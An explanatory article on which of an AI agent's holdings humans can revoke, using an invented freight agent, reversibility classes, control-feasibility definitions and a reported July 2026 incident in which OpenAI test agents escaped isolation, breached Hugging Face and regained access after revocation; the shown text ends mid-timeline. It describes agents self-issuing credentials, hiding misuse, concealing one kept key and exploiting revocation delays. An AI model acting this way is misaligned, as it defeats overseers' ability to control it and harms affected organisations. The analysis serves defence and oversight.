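# Which of an AI system's holdings humans can take back

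## What an AI system can hold, and who can take it back

An AI system at work can draw on more than its own abilities. The people who deploy it give it passwords, a budget and a part in running an office, and over time they come to rely on it. If the system turns out to be misaligned, what can they take back? This question belongs to AI safety, the study of how AI systems might cause harm and how people can prevent it. It is most relevant to loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Whether such a path exists depends in large part on what the systems hold.

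Misalignment is the tendency of an AI system to use its abilities against human intentions, values or norms. A purchasing program that meets its savings target by hiding defective parts from its owners would be misaligned. An AI agent is a system that carries out complex tasks with little or no human oversight, using tools such as a web browser and sometimes passing work to other agents. A credential is a secret or token that a computer service accepts as proof of permission. One example is an API key, which is a string of characters that a program sends with its requests. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

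Misalignment is one reason to take back what an AI system holds, and malfunction is another. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argue that malfunctions would probably continue even if researchers solved misalignment entirely.

### Ability and acquired position

Two copies of the same model have the same abilities, but if one has an internet connection, a company email address and a payment card while the other is stored on a disk, the first can bring about far more. The difference is in their acquired position, which is everything a system can draw on because of its place in the world rather than its own abilities. A holding is one item of that position, such as a key or a bank balance.

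*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, gives the most careful version of this distinction. It calls the resources and opportunities in a system's surroundings affordances, and uses them to define three kinds of capability. A system's absolute capabilities are all the behaviours it could show given any affordances. Its contextual capabilities are the behaviours it could show right now, with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever it could do with affordances it could obtain from its current position. In the paper's examples, a model in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat, but no contextual capability to do so until someone loads it. GPT-4 may fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided, but with web access it could find a calculator, so adding them is a reachable capability. New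 affordances expand a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but don't change its absolute ones.

People can disarm a system by taking away its position and leaving its abilities alone, which doesn't require knowing how to retrain it. But they also have to account for the capabilities it can reach through any access it keeps. Stix and colleagues give the case of a system with access to cloud account creation and credential management, which it could use to allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. An administrator who cancels every key except the one that issues new keys has taken away very little, because the system can issue itself replacements.

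Acquired position also includes more than access to computers. Sharkey and colleagues' list of a system's affordances includes how many people it interacts with and how far it is integrated into the wider world. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, a philosophical paper on what it would mean for AI systems to gain power, Bales (2024) uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of goal. His examples are money and control of broadly useful technologies such as computing and energy generation.

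Seven kinds of holding cover most of what a deployed system could come to have:

- access: the credentials, accounts and permissions through which it reaches other computers
- trust: people's readiness to act on its output without checking it
- institutional dependence: the state of an organisation that can no longer do its work acceptably without the system
- money, in a bank or in forms such as digital tokens
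- legal claims: contracts, shares in companies and other rights that a court would enforce
- hardware, above all the chips that run AI models
- copies of the system's weights

Trust and dependence are easy to confuse because they usually grow together. But when something goes wrong, a department can lose all trust in a system and still depend on it because nobody left knows how to do the work. A system can run without money or anyone's trust, but not without hardware and a copy of its weights.

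### Holding through others

A system seldom owns any of this in law. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who wrote that the law does not treat AI agents as bearers of rights or responsibilities, so the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think that dividing them among humans will not be enough once agents work for long periods with little supervision. They propose an "A-corp", a company that humans would own and AI systems would run, and that could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Current law does not provide for A-corps, and they note that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons.

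For now, a person or company must hold things on an AI system's behalf. This may be the developer, which trained the model and may also run it on its own servers. More often it is the operator, the business that puts the agent to work, issues its credentials and pays its bills. The contracts and bank accounts are in the name of a company, which may be the operator, a subsidiary or a supplier. The last possibility is a private person whom the system has persuaded to keep an account or a computer for it. Stix and colleagues take seriously the prospect that advanced systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more than the systems should have.

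Who can revoke a holding, meaning end the AI system's future use of it, depends on the intermediary through which the system holds it. A bank takes instructions from the account holder and a cloud provider from its customer, so an operator that wants its money or servers back knows whom to contact. If the system has persuaded a private person to let it use their account, the account still lawfully belongs to that person, and anyone else needs their consent or a court order to end the system's use of it.

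Engineers can also design systems so that the agent holds even less. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, covers designs in which a custodian keeps the credentials, checks each request against what the agent may do, and then performs the operation. The custodian can cut the agent off by refusing its next request. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, one of several schemes that *Provable Authority* (2026) compares, the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of a transaction, so the agent can hold permission to spend without holding money. An agent that holds the key itself, however, can copy it. According to *AI Identity* (2026), anyone can replicate an API key or a model file indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies.

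Several parties may also share responsibility for one agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the typical agent as acting for a human sponsor, under an operator's policy, through subordinate agents and across organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides responsibility for managing agents among developers, deployers, cloud providers and the open-source community, and concludes that none of them can ensure an agent's security alone. This division also makes it harder to take things back, because each party can revoke its own part but somebody has to know what all the parts are. One remedy, which *AI Identity* attributes to the Non-Human Identity Management Group, is a central registry that names an owner for every identity an organisation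 issues to software.

### How holdings accumulate

People will have given an AI system much of what it holds, for ordinary reasons, though discussions of AI takeover tend to focus on systems that seize power. According to Bales, some people take the prospect of takeover seriously partly because humans "will have handed these systems a great deal of power". He doubts that AI systems will seek power insatiably, but that matters less here because a system could end up holding a great deal without ever seeking anything.

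Organisations widen AI systems' permissions mainly for convenience and money. Stix and colleagues expect even organisations that begin carefully to do this over time, because a system with more permissions earns more. They have not measured this, but the way companies treat older software makes it believable. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), developers in most organisations create long-lived credentials for the accounts that programs use, embed them in configuration files, attach standing permissions and never review them. Surveys by the security company CyberArk, cited in the same work, estimate that a typical enterprise has several dozen such machine identities for every human one. An organisation that manages its agents this way will not have an accurate list of what they hold.

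Dependence builds up even less noticeably. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI "gaining" it. On this view, what matters is what humans have become unable to do. Bengio and colleagues use the term "passive loss of control" for the large-scale version, in which broad adoption of AI undermines human control through over-reliance.

Delegation is not in itself a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate may keep effective decision rights, replacements for the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. By their account, delegation becomes permanent disempowerment only when these no longer offer a realistic way to reverse it. This condition can be checked for each of the system's holdings.

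### An invented example: the freight company

Imagine a mid-sized freight company that has used an AI purchasing agent for two years. The company, the agent and all the figures are invented. The agent buys fuel, tyres, repairs and warehouse space, and it has done the job well. Nobody set out to give it power. Its holdings grew one request at a time, and they now look like this:

| Kind of holding | What the agent has | In whose name or hands | Who could act first |
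|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 40 credentials | The company and the outside services that accept them | The company's administrators, or each service |
| Trust | Staff who approve its orders unread | The staff | The staff and their managers |
| Institutional dependence | A purchasing team of two, formerly twelve | The company | Senior management |
| Money | 2 million dollars in a bank account | The company | The company and its bank |
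| Money | Digital tokens worth 500,000 dollars | Whoever has the key, at present the agent | Anyone who can get the key |
| Legal claims | 120 supplier contracts | The company and its suppliers | The company, within the terms of each contract |
| Hardware | 64 rented AI chips | A cloud provider, with the company as its customer | The provider or the company |
| Copies of the weights | A model whose weights are public | Everyone who has downloaded it | Each person with a copy, for that copy only |

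The public weights are only part of the agent. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an AI system, which also includes its standing instructions and the databases it consults. A stranger who downloads the model gets none of the freight company's credentials or contracts, but does get the misalignment if it lies in the weights.

A company like this would be ahead of common practice in 2026, but not by much. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), from the payments trade news site PYMNTS, reports that agents already negotiate supplier contracts. A survey in PYMNTS's *Ramp Launches AI Agents to Automate Corporate Procurement* (2026) found that 25% of US firms with at least $1 billion in annual revenue use generative AI somewhere between ordering goods and paying for them, and that another 48% are considering it, though "use" may mean very little here. Even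 AlixPartners, a consulting firm with an interest in selling such projects, found in *The Future Of Procurement* (2026) that only about 5% of organisations had fully deployed AI across purchasing, and that 60% were planning or piloting it.

### The common ranking

A common ranking orders these holdings by how hard they are to take back. Access is the easiest, since an administrator can cancel a key in moments. Trust and institutional dependence come next. People can reverse both, but slowly, because habits last and a company cannot rehire ten buyers overnight. Money, legal claims, hardware and copies of the weights are the hardest, and may be impossible to recover.

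This claim still needs testing, and its strongest support concerns model weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a model's risks as spreading irreversibly once its developer has released the weights. But that concern is mainly about people misusing published models, and it applies only indirectly to an agent that copies itself.

The freight company gives some reason for doubt about the rest. Its bank balance and its tokens are both money, but a bank can act only on the balance. Its chips are in a building owned by a provider that can switch them off. The kind of holding may matter less than the person or body through whom the system holds it.

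How hard a holding is to recover is also separate from how dangerous it is. A holding could be impossible to recover and still do little to bring on a point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome. For example, nobody can recall the freight agent's model from the internet. That was already true on the agent's first day at work, when the purchasing office still had twelve buyers who could have carried on without the agent.

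## What counts as revoking a holding

Taking something back from an AI system can mean revocation, restoration, or compensation. Revocation ends the system's future use of a holding, whether or not anyone undoes the past effects. Restoration returns the world to its state before the system gained or used the holding. Compensation makes up for a loss in some other way when restoration is impossible.

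Suppose the freight company's agent spends 30,000 dollars on tyres that nobody needs. The company could end the agent's access to its bank account, which is revocation, but the money would still be gone. The bank might reverse the payment before the supplier used the money, which comes close to restoration. Or the supplier might keep the money and offer credit towards next year's tyres, which is compensation. If the company only gets its money back, it hasn't revoked anything, because the agent still has access to the account and can place the same order again.

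Lawyers and database engineers drew similar distinctions long before AI agents became a concern. The United Nations International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility require a state that has committed a wrongful act to "re-establish the situation which existed before the wrongful act was committed". The duty lapses, and compensation matters more, where this is materially impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit.

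*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long database operation into a series of short ones. If the series cannot finish, the database runs "compensating transactions" to amend the part it has already done. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) explained that simply undoing an operation is often unworkable, because once another operation has read its result, everything that relied on that result must be undone too, and this can cascade out of control. The paper gives the example of a customer who returns goods. The shop can give a refund, but the sale may also have prompted an order for new stock and put the customer on a mailing list, and the shop has to decide what to do about each. Its records end up consistent, but not necessarily the same as if the sale had never happened.

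### Messages, refunds and copied databases

Deleting a message removes it from the server, but anyone who read it may still remember it. If the harm came from people reading the message, deletion doesn't undo it. The sender of a mistaken notice can follow it with a cancellation. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for software that reverses agents' actions in other applications, classes this as compensation. The design's undo screen also marks the steps that the software cannot reverse, so that users don't believe everything has been restored.

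A refund looks more like restoration, because the same sum comes back. But *Task-State Governance* lists completed financial settlements as irreversible, whereas *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), a proposal for shared systems to govern agents, cites banks' power to void fraudulent transactions as an example of reversal that already works. Both can be right, because a bank can sometimes undo a payment that the agent who made it usually cannot. Easy refunds also create a moral hazard, according to *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, because developers and users who expect somebody else to reverse an agent's mistakes have less reason to watch it.

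Revoking a key ends the access it gives but does not take back data already copied with it. In August 2025 an attacker obtained tokens belonging to Drift, a sales application made by Salesloft. The tokens gave access to customer records that other companies kept with the software provider Salesforce. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the attacker used them to export large volumes of data from 8 August until at least 18 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* reports that Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce. By then the attacker had used one holding (a key) to get another (a copy of the records), and Salesloft could cancel only the key. An AI agent with the same tokens could also have copied the records.

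Even changes inside an agent can't always be fully undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) treats an agent's context, the text it is working from, as always reversible because someone can cut it back to an earlier point, and the outside world as only partly reversible. This overstates how reversible an agent is if it keeps memories between tasks. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of such agents, deleting an item from the main store can leave its content behind in summaries and other derived copies. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey describe any means of rolling an agent back. Rollback may matter little for much of what agents store, which is disposable, and the survey considers this objection. But the objection doesn't apply to stored credentials and permissions, which can affect what an agent does long after the session in which it got them.

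### Reversibility classes

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), of Two Much Labs in Singapore, propose five classes for grading agents' actions by how far anyone can undo them. Each class has a default rule for how freely an agent may act. The freight examples in the last column are invented.

| Class | Criterion | Default rule | Freight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | Reading a price list |
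| R1, restorable | Exact restoration is possible | Act, then notify | Editing a private spreadsheet that has a saved earlier version |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Booking a warehouse that charges a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | Giving a new account access to the ordering system |
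| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the result | Never act alone | Emailing the customer list to an outsider |

Exact restoration has three conditions. Somebody must have recorded the prior state in full. The person or program restoring it must already have the authority to write it back without anyone else's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A log of everything the agent did might meet only the first condition. Because of the third condition, Waghmare and Sufi are stricter about messages than *Task-State Governance*. They put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete it afterwards.

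A change's class depends on who is trying to reverse it. If an agent gives another account access to the ordering system, the change is in R3 because the agent would need a human to reverse it, even though a human administrator may find that easy. The classes are therefore a guide to what an agent should do without asking. People who want to take back an agent's holdings have to judge again how easily they could reverse each change themselves.

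Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools that agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to other software. They put 333 tools (62.1%) in R0, 115 (21.5%) in R4, and the other 88 in the three classes in between. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4. These classifications are draft judgments, made with AI assistance, about the broadest use each tool allows, and they don't measure how often agents use the tools that way.

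Usage data give a much lower figure. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, reports that only 0.8% of a large sample of tool calls made by customers' agents appeared irreversible. This doesn't contradict the other figure, since an agent may have an email tool but mostly read files. Anthropic had its model Claude classify the calls and could not inspect the underlying data by hand. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where repeated file edits swell the total. At a rate of 0.8%, a million calls would still include about 8,000 that appear irreversible.

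Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, and his ratings matched the draft in only 75 cases (50.7%). This match rate doesn't measure accuracy. Sufi is a co-author, and he approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so neither the matches nor the mismatches are independent evidence. The sample also included every tool in R1 and R2, the classes where disagreement is most likely. His ratings matched the draft for 58 of the 68 tools drafted as R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in between. If the sample had had the same mix of classes as the full list, the match rate would have been about 74% (a rough calculation from the published figures).

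The review shows where the definitions are loose. The ratings differed partly because of assumptions about whether outsiders would see a change and who could carry out the recovery. The reviewer's rating was more pessimistic in 67 of the 73 mismatches. "Harmless" and "gone for good" therefore seem fairly easy to recognise, but the middle of the scale requires judgment, and a good part of what the freight agent holds belongs there.

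Waghmare and Sufi also ran small experiments on restoration, using made-up files and databases. When someone had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased that person's work every time. Merging the versions worked if the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but not if they were on the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row added to it later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check for successful restoration would have passed. For the freight company, this means that restoration would erase more honest work with every month that staff and suppliers build on the agent's orders, and after two years hardly anyone would want the old ordering system back.

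### Stopping the harm and keeping the service

Classes of single actions don't settle whether a system has lost the power to do something, because it may have another way of doing it. Han and Boyle, of New York University, address this in a research agenda for groups of cooperating agents. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, define the interventions that are feasible at a given moment. In slightly simplified notation:

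F(h) = { J in A(h) : Risk(J, h) ≤ ε and Service(J, h) ≥ u }

- h is the history so far, together with the current state of the agents, their memories, their delegated powers and their surroundings.
- A(h) is the set of interventions open to an authorised supervisor, within a stated part of the world and a stated budget for responding.
- J is one of those interventions, either a single cut or a continuing policy.
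- Risk(J, h) is the worst-case probability that a specified prohibited effect still happens within a fixed period, allowing for a declared list of ways in which the agents might adapt or repair what the supervisor has cut.
- ε (epsilon) is the risk ceiling, the highest probability that people will accept.
- Service(J, h) is the useful work that continues, and u is the service floor, the least that people will accept.
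- F(h) is the set of interventions that meet both limits. If it is empty, the supervisor can no longer stop the effect and keep the service.

Han and Boyle give the example of a delivery operation run by agents. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out the vehicles, and repair agents keep the communication links working. At first every trip needs a fresh route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it while deliveries continue elsewhere. As the agents improve, the checkers start keeping verified routes as reusable plans, and the repair agents learn to restore failed links. The next time the supervisor closes a region, a checker passes an old plan to a dispatcher over a repaired link, and the vehicles drive in. No agent has exceeded its role, and until the closure both the volume of deliveries and the compliance records looked fine. The supervisor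 can still withhold routes, but doing so no longer closes the region. Han and Boyle call such a restriction "operable but ineffective".

As a remedy, Han and Boyle suggest a gate at the point of dispatch that lets a vehicle leave only with a current authorisation for its region. The checkers can keep their old plans, since a plan is no longer enough to dispatch a vehicle. Han and Boyle give no figures, so the ones below are invented, with a risk ceiling of 1% and a service floor of 80% of normal deliveries to other regions.

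| Intervention | Chance that a vehicle still enters | Deliveries elsewhere | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding routes, before the agents learn | 0.5% | 95% | Yes |
| Withholding routes, after the agents learn | 60% | 95% | No |
| Dispatch gate, after the agents learn | 0.5% | 90% | Yes |
| Total shutdown | 0% | 0% | No |

Total shutdown meets any risk ceiling but fails any service floor above zero, because a system that isn't running sends no vehicles anywhere. Han and Boyle still count it as a legitimate outcome when no safe way of resuming exists. But a supervisor whose only effective intervention is shutdown has to give up the whole service to use it, and that loss may be tolerable for a freight company but not for a hospital. The zero in the risk column is also correct only if the shutdown reaches every running copy of the system.

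An intervention can also work even when no one can know that it does. If the records don't show that a dispatcher has delegated its authority to another agent, the gate may still work, but the supervisor cannot rule out that the delegate is bypassing it. Han and Boyle therefore distinguish effective control from justified control, which requires that the intervention would work in every situation compatible with the records.

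Han and Boyle have not tested any of this on a working system, and the risk term would be very hard to fill in. Somebody has to list in advance how the agents might adapt, and a capable system may find a way that isn't on the list. Han and Boyle admit that the gate in their own example is easy to add once the bypass is known, but that it is hard to know the bypass in advance. Still, the definition is right that the freight company has effectively revoked a credential only if the agent can't get the same result some other way.

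### The race against exchange

Time enters Han and Boyle's definition through the fixed period over which they measure risk and through the response budget. Neither directly compares how fast people act with how fast a system can swap one holding for another, so that comparison needs a condition of its own. The one below is this reference's own simplification and not an established result. Revocation succeeds only if

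detection + decision + execution < exchange

where all four are lengths of time. The three on the left add up to the revocation time, which runs from the first misuse of a holding until the system can no longer use it. The one on the right is how long the system needs, from the same moment, to turn the holding into something else.

Suppose the freight agent starts to open an account with a second cloud provider and plans to pay from the company's bank account. The provider spends 72 hours checking new customers and takes no money until it has finished. The company's accountants notice after 20 hours, a director takes 4 hours to decide, and the bank takes 2 hours to block the agent. The agent therefore loses the bank account after 26 hours, before it can spend any of the money on chips.

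Now suppose the agent uses a key to copy the customer database to a server outside the company, which takes 3 hours. The accountants and the director are as quick as before, and an administrator cancels the key in 5 minutes. The whole process takes 24 hours and 5 minutes, and by then the copy has been complete for most of a day. Cancelling the key in one second would not have prevented the copy. People who call access easy to take back usually mean this last step, and even that can lag, since services don't always stop accepting a cancelled key at once. In the Salesloft case, twelve days passed between the first exports and the announcement that the connections were closed.

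The company could do better by shortening the other two steps. Han and Boyle propose, as a default for debate, that supervisors should have advance permission to impose certain narrow restrictions at once and review them afterwards, while lifting a restriction would need new evidence and independent approval. With this rule and an alarm after 30 minutes, the administrator could cut off the copying after 35 minutes, when about a fifth of the database would already be outside the company.

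The condition is crude. It treats exchange as a single event, when a system may exchange a holding bit by bit. It also measures time from the first misuse, but a system could make its copies beforehand, during ordinary work that nobody would call misuse. And even if the system exchanges a holding before humans revoke it, they may still be able to revoke the new one, as with a second cloud account if the provider cooperates.

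### Five questions for every holding

The conditions for exact restoration, Han and Boyle's definition and the timing condition together suggest what to ask about anything an AI system holds:

- Who has the authority to take it back? Restoration needs someone who can already write the old state back, and an intervention counts only if the supervisor may carry it out.
- Can they find all of it? A supervisor with incomplete records may have effective control but can't justify relying on it.
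- How long does it take, from the first misuse to the end of use?
- What does it cost, in lost service and in later work that the recovery would destroy?
- Can it regrow? A system may repair what people cut, or rebuild it from holdings that it still has.

In the first case, the freight agent cooperates fully. The administrators have the authority to cancel its 40 credentials, and the agent gives them a complete list, including an unrecorded one that it created for a test. It transfers the digital tokens to a key that only the company has, deletes its copies of company data, and doesn't rebuild anything it gives up. The company hardly needs to hurry, because the agent isn't trying to exchange anything. The agent can go on ordering fuel under supervision while the two remaining buyers hire and train others, so the company doesn't suddenly lose the service.

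Even a well-behaved agent can't hand back what third parties now have, because it has no power over them. A supplier that has read the company's price limits will remember them in the next negotiation. Another has spent the money it received, and 120 suppliers have contracts they can enforce against the company. To deal with these, the company has to ask, pay or wait.

If the agent resists, the company, its bank and its cloud provider have the same authority as before, but revoking the agent's holdings becomes harder. The company must find the credentials without the agent's help, and its records may omit those the agent issued to itself. The agent can hide its misuse to delay detection, and meanwhile exchange whatever it expects to lose. The company may have to revoke everything at once, leaving two buyers to do the work of twelve. If it misses the credential that issues new ones, the agent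 can use that credential to replace the rest. So the company can't judge any holding entirely in isolation, because the agent may be able to use another to replace it.

The company also can't rely on the agent to report which kind of holding it has. Han and Boyle warn against relying on a group of agents' own reports about who holds authority, since the agents under restriction write those reports. An agent could promptly hand over 39 of its 40 credentials and look very helpful to the administrators while still keeping one.

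## Keys, accounts and permissions

The common ranking puts access first among the holdings that people can take back, and the way computer services check credentials explains why. Hutchings, Bouhmad and Varley divide this check into three parts in *Securing non-human identities*. The principal is whoever or whatever makes a request, such as a purchasing agent. The credential proves the principal's identity, like a passport, and the policy sets out what the principal may do, like a visa. An administrator can cancel the credential, narrow the policy, or disable the principal's whole account.

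Suppose an administrator at the freight company cancels the agent's key to the ordering system. The key's issuer keeps a record of valid keys, and each server checks requests against that record or a recent copy of it. When the administrator tells the issuer to delete the key, the issuer updates the record. Once the update reaches the servers, they refuse any request that comes with the key.

A key works only while the issuer's record lists it, so an administrator can disable every copy at once by changing that record, however many copies the agent has made and wherever it has put them. The administrator doesn't need the agent's cooperation, a court order or a search of anyone's computers. The cancellation lasts only if the agent can't alter the record. Copies of model weights can't be disabled this way because they don't depend on such a record.

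### Long-lived keys, short-lived tokens and access passed on

A long-lived key works until someone cancels it, so it can easily outlast the project that needed it.

A short-lived token expires, typically after minutes or hours, and the program using it has to request another. If administrators stop the renewals, access ends when the current token expires, even if they have lost track of it. They may not be able to end access sooner, because many of these tokens carry a digital signature that a server can check without consulting any record, and a server that checks only the signature will accept a token until it expires. Anyone who gets the signing key can also make new tokens.

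A user can also give another program access without sharing a password, usually through a standard called OAuth, in which the service issues the program its own token. The tokens in the Salesloft case gave this kind of access. The user can cancel the token at the service, but has to remember that the connection exists. Hutchings and colleagues, writing for the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, admit that its customers previously had no central place to see which applications they had let in. Customers now have a list where they can revoke each application's access. If an agent has connected other programs through OAuth, cancelling the agent's own password may leave them all working.

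If someone exposes one of Cloudflare's new tokens in a public repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site, Cloudflare cancels it without waiting for a human decision. These tokens have a recognisable prefix and a checksum, a few characters calculated from the rest that show whether the token is genuine. GitHub scans for them whenever someone submits code. If it finds one in a public repository, it notifies Cloudflare, which cancels the token and then emails the customer. In a private repository, GitHub only warns the customer. Older tokens still work but lack the new format, so customers have to replace them to get the full benefit.

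### How long a deleted key keeps working

Aikido, a company that sells software security tools, measured how long Google API keys keep working after deletion. Google tells customers in the confirmation window that a deleted key "can no longer be used to make API requests". *Google API keys keep working after you delete them* (Leon, 2026) describes ten trials over two days. In each trial, the testers created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until several minutes had passed without a valid response. The last successful request came nearly 8 minutes after deletion in the quickest trial and nearly 23 minutes in the slowest, with a median of about 16 minutes.

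Access also faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5% in another. Aikido ran five more trials from rented computers in three regions. The median success rate over the whole period was 22% from Asia, against about 49% from both the eastern United States and western Europe. Leon can't explain the difference without seeing inside Google's systems, but an intruder could keep sending requests until one reached a server with the old record.

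The testers ran only ten trials and limited their request rate, so the true worst case may be longer. Even a huge service can disable keys faster, though. Google's service account keys, which programs use, stopped working after about 5 seconds, and a newer type of key for its Gemini models stopped after about a minute. But even a few seconds can be enough for an agent to regain access. Leon cites earlier research by Eduard Agavriloae, who found that deleted keys for Amazon's cloud service kept working for about 4 seconds and could be used to create new credentials in that time.

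Google first closed Aikido's report as "won't fix", apparently because it saw the delay as a known property of the system and not a security problem. On 22 May 2026 it reopened the report and gave it priority P0, which Enterprise DNA (2026), a business training site, describes as Google's highest. Enterprise DNA adds that Google had announced no timeline for a fix, and neither account reports a fix. Leon advises customers to assume that deletion takes 30 minutes and to watch for use of the key during that time. They can't speed up the deletion, and Google's console doesn't show when it has finished. Google also lets customers restore deleted keys, so an agent with administrative rights could presumably reverse the deletion.

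For the freight company, the delay would matter only if everything else went quickly. In the earlier example with the fast alarm, about a fifth of the customer database was outside the company when the administrator cancelled the key. Another 23 minutes would raise that share to almost a third if every request succeeded.

### Keys that nobody cancels

Many leaked keys keep working for years. GitGuardian, which sells tools that search code for passwords and keys, found working credentials in public code repositories in 2022 and kept testing them. Four years later, 64% still worked, according to *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (GitGuardian, 2026). The company's blog post on the report (GitGuardian, 2026) dates that test to January 2026 and gives a figure of nearly 70% for the same credentials a year earlier. A higher share of more recent leaks still worked: 66% of those from 2023,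 70% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. If the groups are comparable, owners cancel about a quarter of leaked credentials fairly soon and very few after that.

This doesn't show that cancelling a key is hard. Some owners don't know that theirs leaked. Others know but leave it alone because a running service depends on it, and replacing it can break the service. GitGuardian also has an obvious interest in alarming figures, and it can count only the credentials it can test. By its own estimate, about 46% of critical credentials come from providers with no way to check them. Some of the leaked keys may also give access to nothing of value.

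Organisations that do act are often slow. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a survey in which 24% of organisations said they take more than 24 hours to revoke or replace a credential that may have leaked. About 30% take more than a day just to work out what a serious leak is and how urgent it is. More than 16% don't track the creation of new identities for AI systems at all, so they would have to find some of the credentials before they could cancel them. Oasis Security, which sells products for managing these identities, commissioned the survey. The organisations were reporting on themselves, but they have little reason to exaggerate their own slowness.

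### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's published timestamps provide an unusually good record of people trying to take access away from AI agents, although OpenAI is describing its own mistakes and chose what to include.

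The trouble began in an internal OpenAI service that supplied the agents with software packages. An agent tried to break into the service on 8 May, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed some disallowed internet access around that time. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the service and created accounts for themselves. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. Responders found one of the accounts on 5 July, and later that day OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The shutdown and revocation took less than a day, but they came eight days after the alert and about 40 days after agents first reached the internet through the service. OpenAI has since conceded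 that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The revocation also did not last. OpenAI brought a rebuilt service online early on 6 July, and on 8 July, less than 47 hours later, agents reached the internet through it by a different route. OpenAI had cancelled the right credentials and closed the flaw it knew about. In Han and Boyle's terms, this was operable but ineffective, because the agents could still get out.

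Outside OpenAI, one of the agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on 10 July and shared them with the others. The next day the agents began extracting secrets from Hugging Face's own servers. GitGuardian's figures are relevant because an agent can acquire any leaked key that nobody has cancelled, even if no one gives it access.

Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's timeline, which puts the last recovered action on the afternoon of 13 July, so the agents were inside for about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's monitoring software recognised the larger intrusion by combining a number of faint signs. However, it didn't rate its alert as critical, and no page went out to the on-call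 team straight away. Hugging Face promises in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a serious alert will now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face then shut down the vulnerable service, revoked the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised machines. Cancelling a few keys would not have been enough, because the agents had used one stolen key to register outside devices on the company's private network 181 times, and on 11 servers they had set up programs that could return after someone deleted individual copies. The agents also had administrative control of more than one group of servers, through a credential that several groups shared.

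The company also had to work out what the agents had taken. Most of the exposed credentials didn't appear in the logs as readable text, so a routine search found only a fraction of them. Hugging Face used AI models to go through more than 17,000 recorded events and map which credentials the agents had touched, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution. An organisation that can't tell which keys an intruder has seen can still protect itself by replacing all of them, but this takes much more work and causes much more disruption.

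The agents downloaded four private code repositories, and read an internal operational database and the contents of five datasets related to the tests. The company could make the passwords and keys they took worthless by changing them, but nobody can do that to source code or test answers. Schneier quotes Hugging Face's assurance that the five datasets were the only customer content the agents accessed. The permanent loss therefore seems fairly small, but that has more to do with the agents' goal than with how fast anyone stopped them.

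### The alert of 19 July

OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible, and some of them were still active on its own systems. On 13 July the agents had stolen a signing key and used it to forge administrator tokens. OpenAI's next alert came six days later. The times below are from its report.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
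| 19 July, 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
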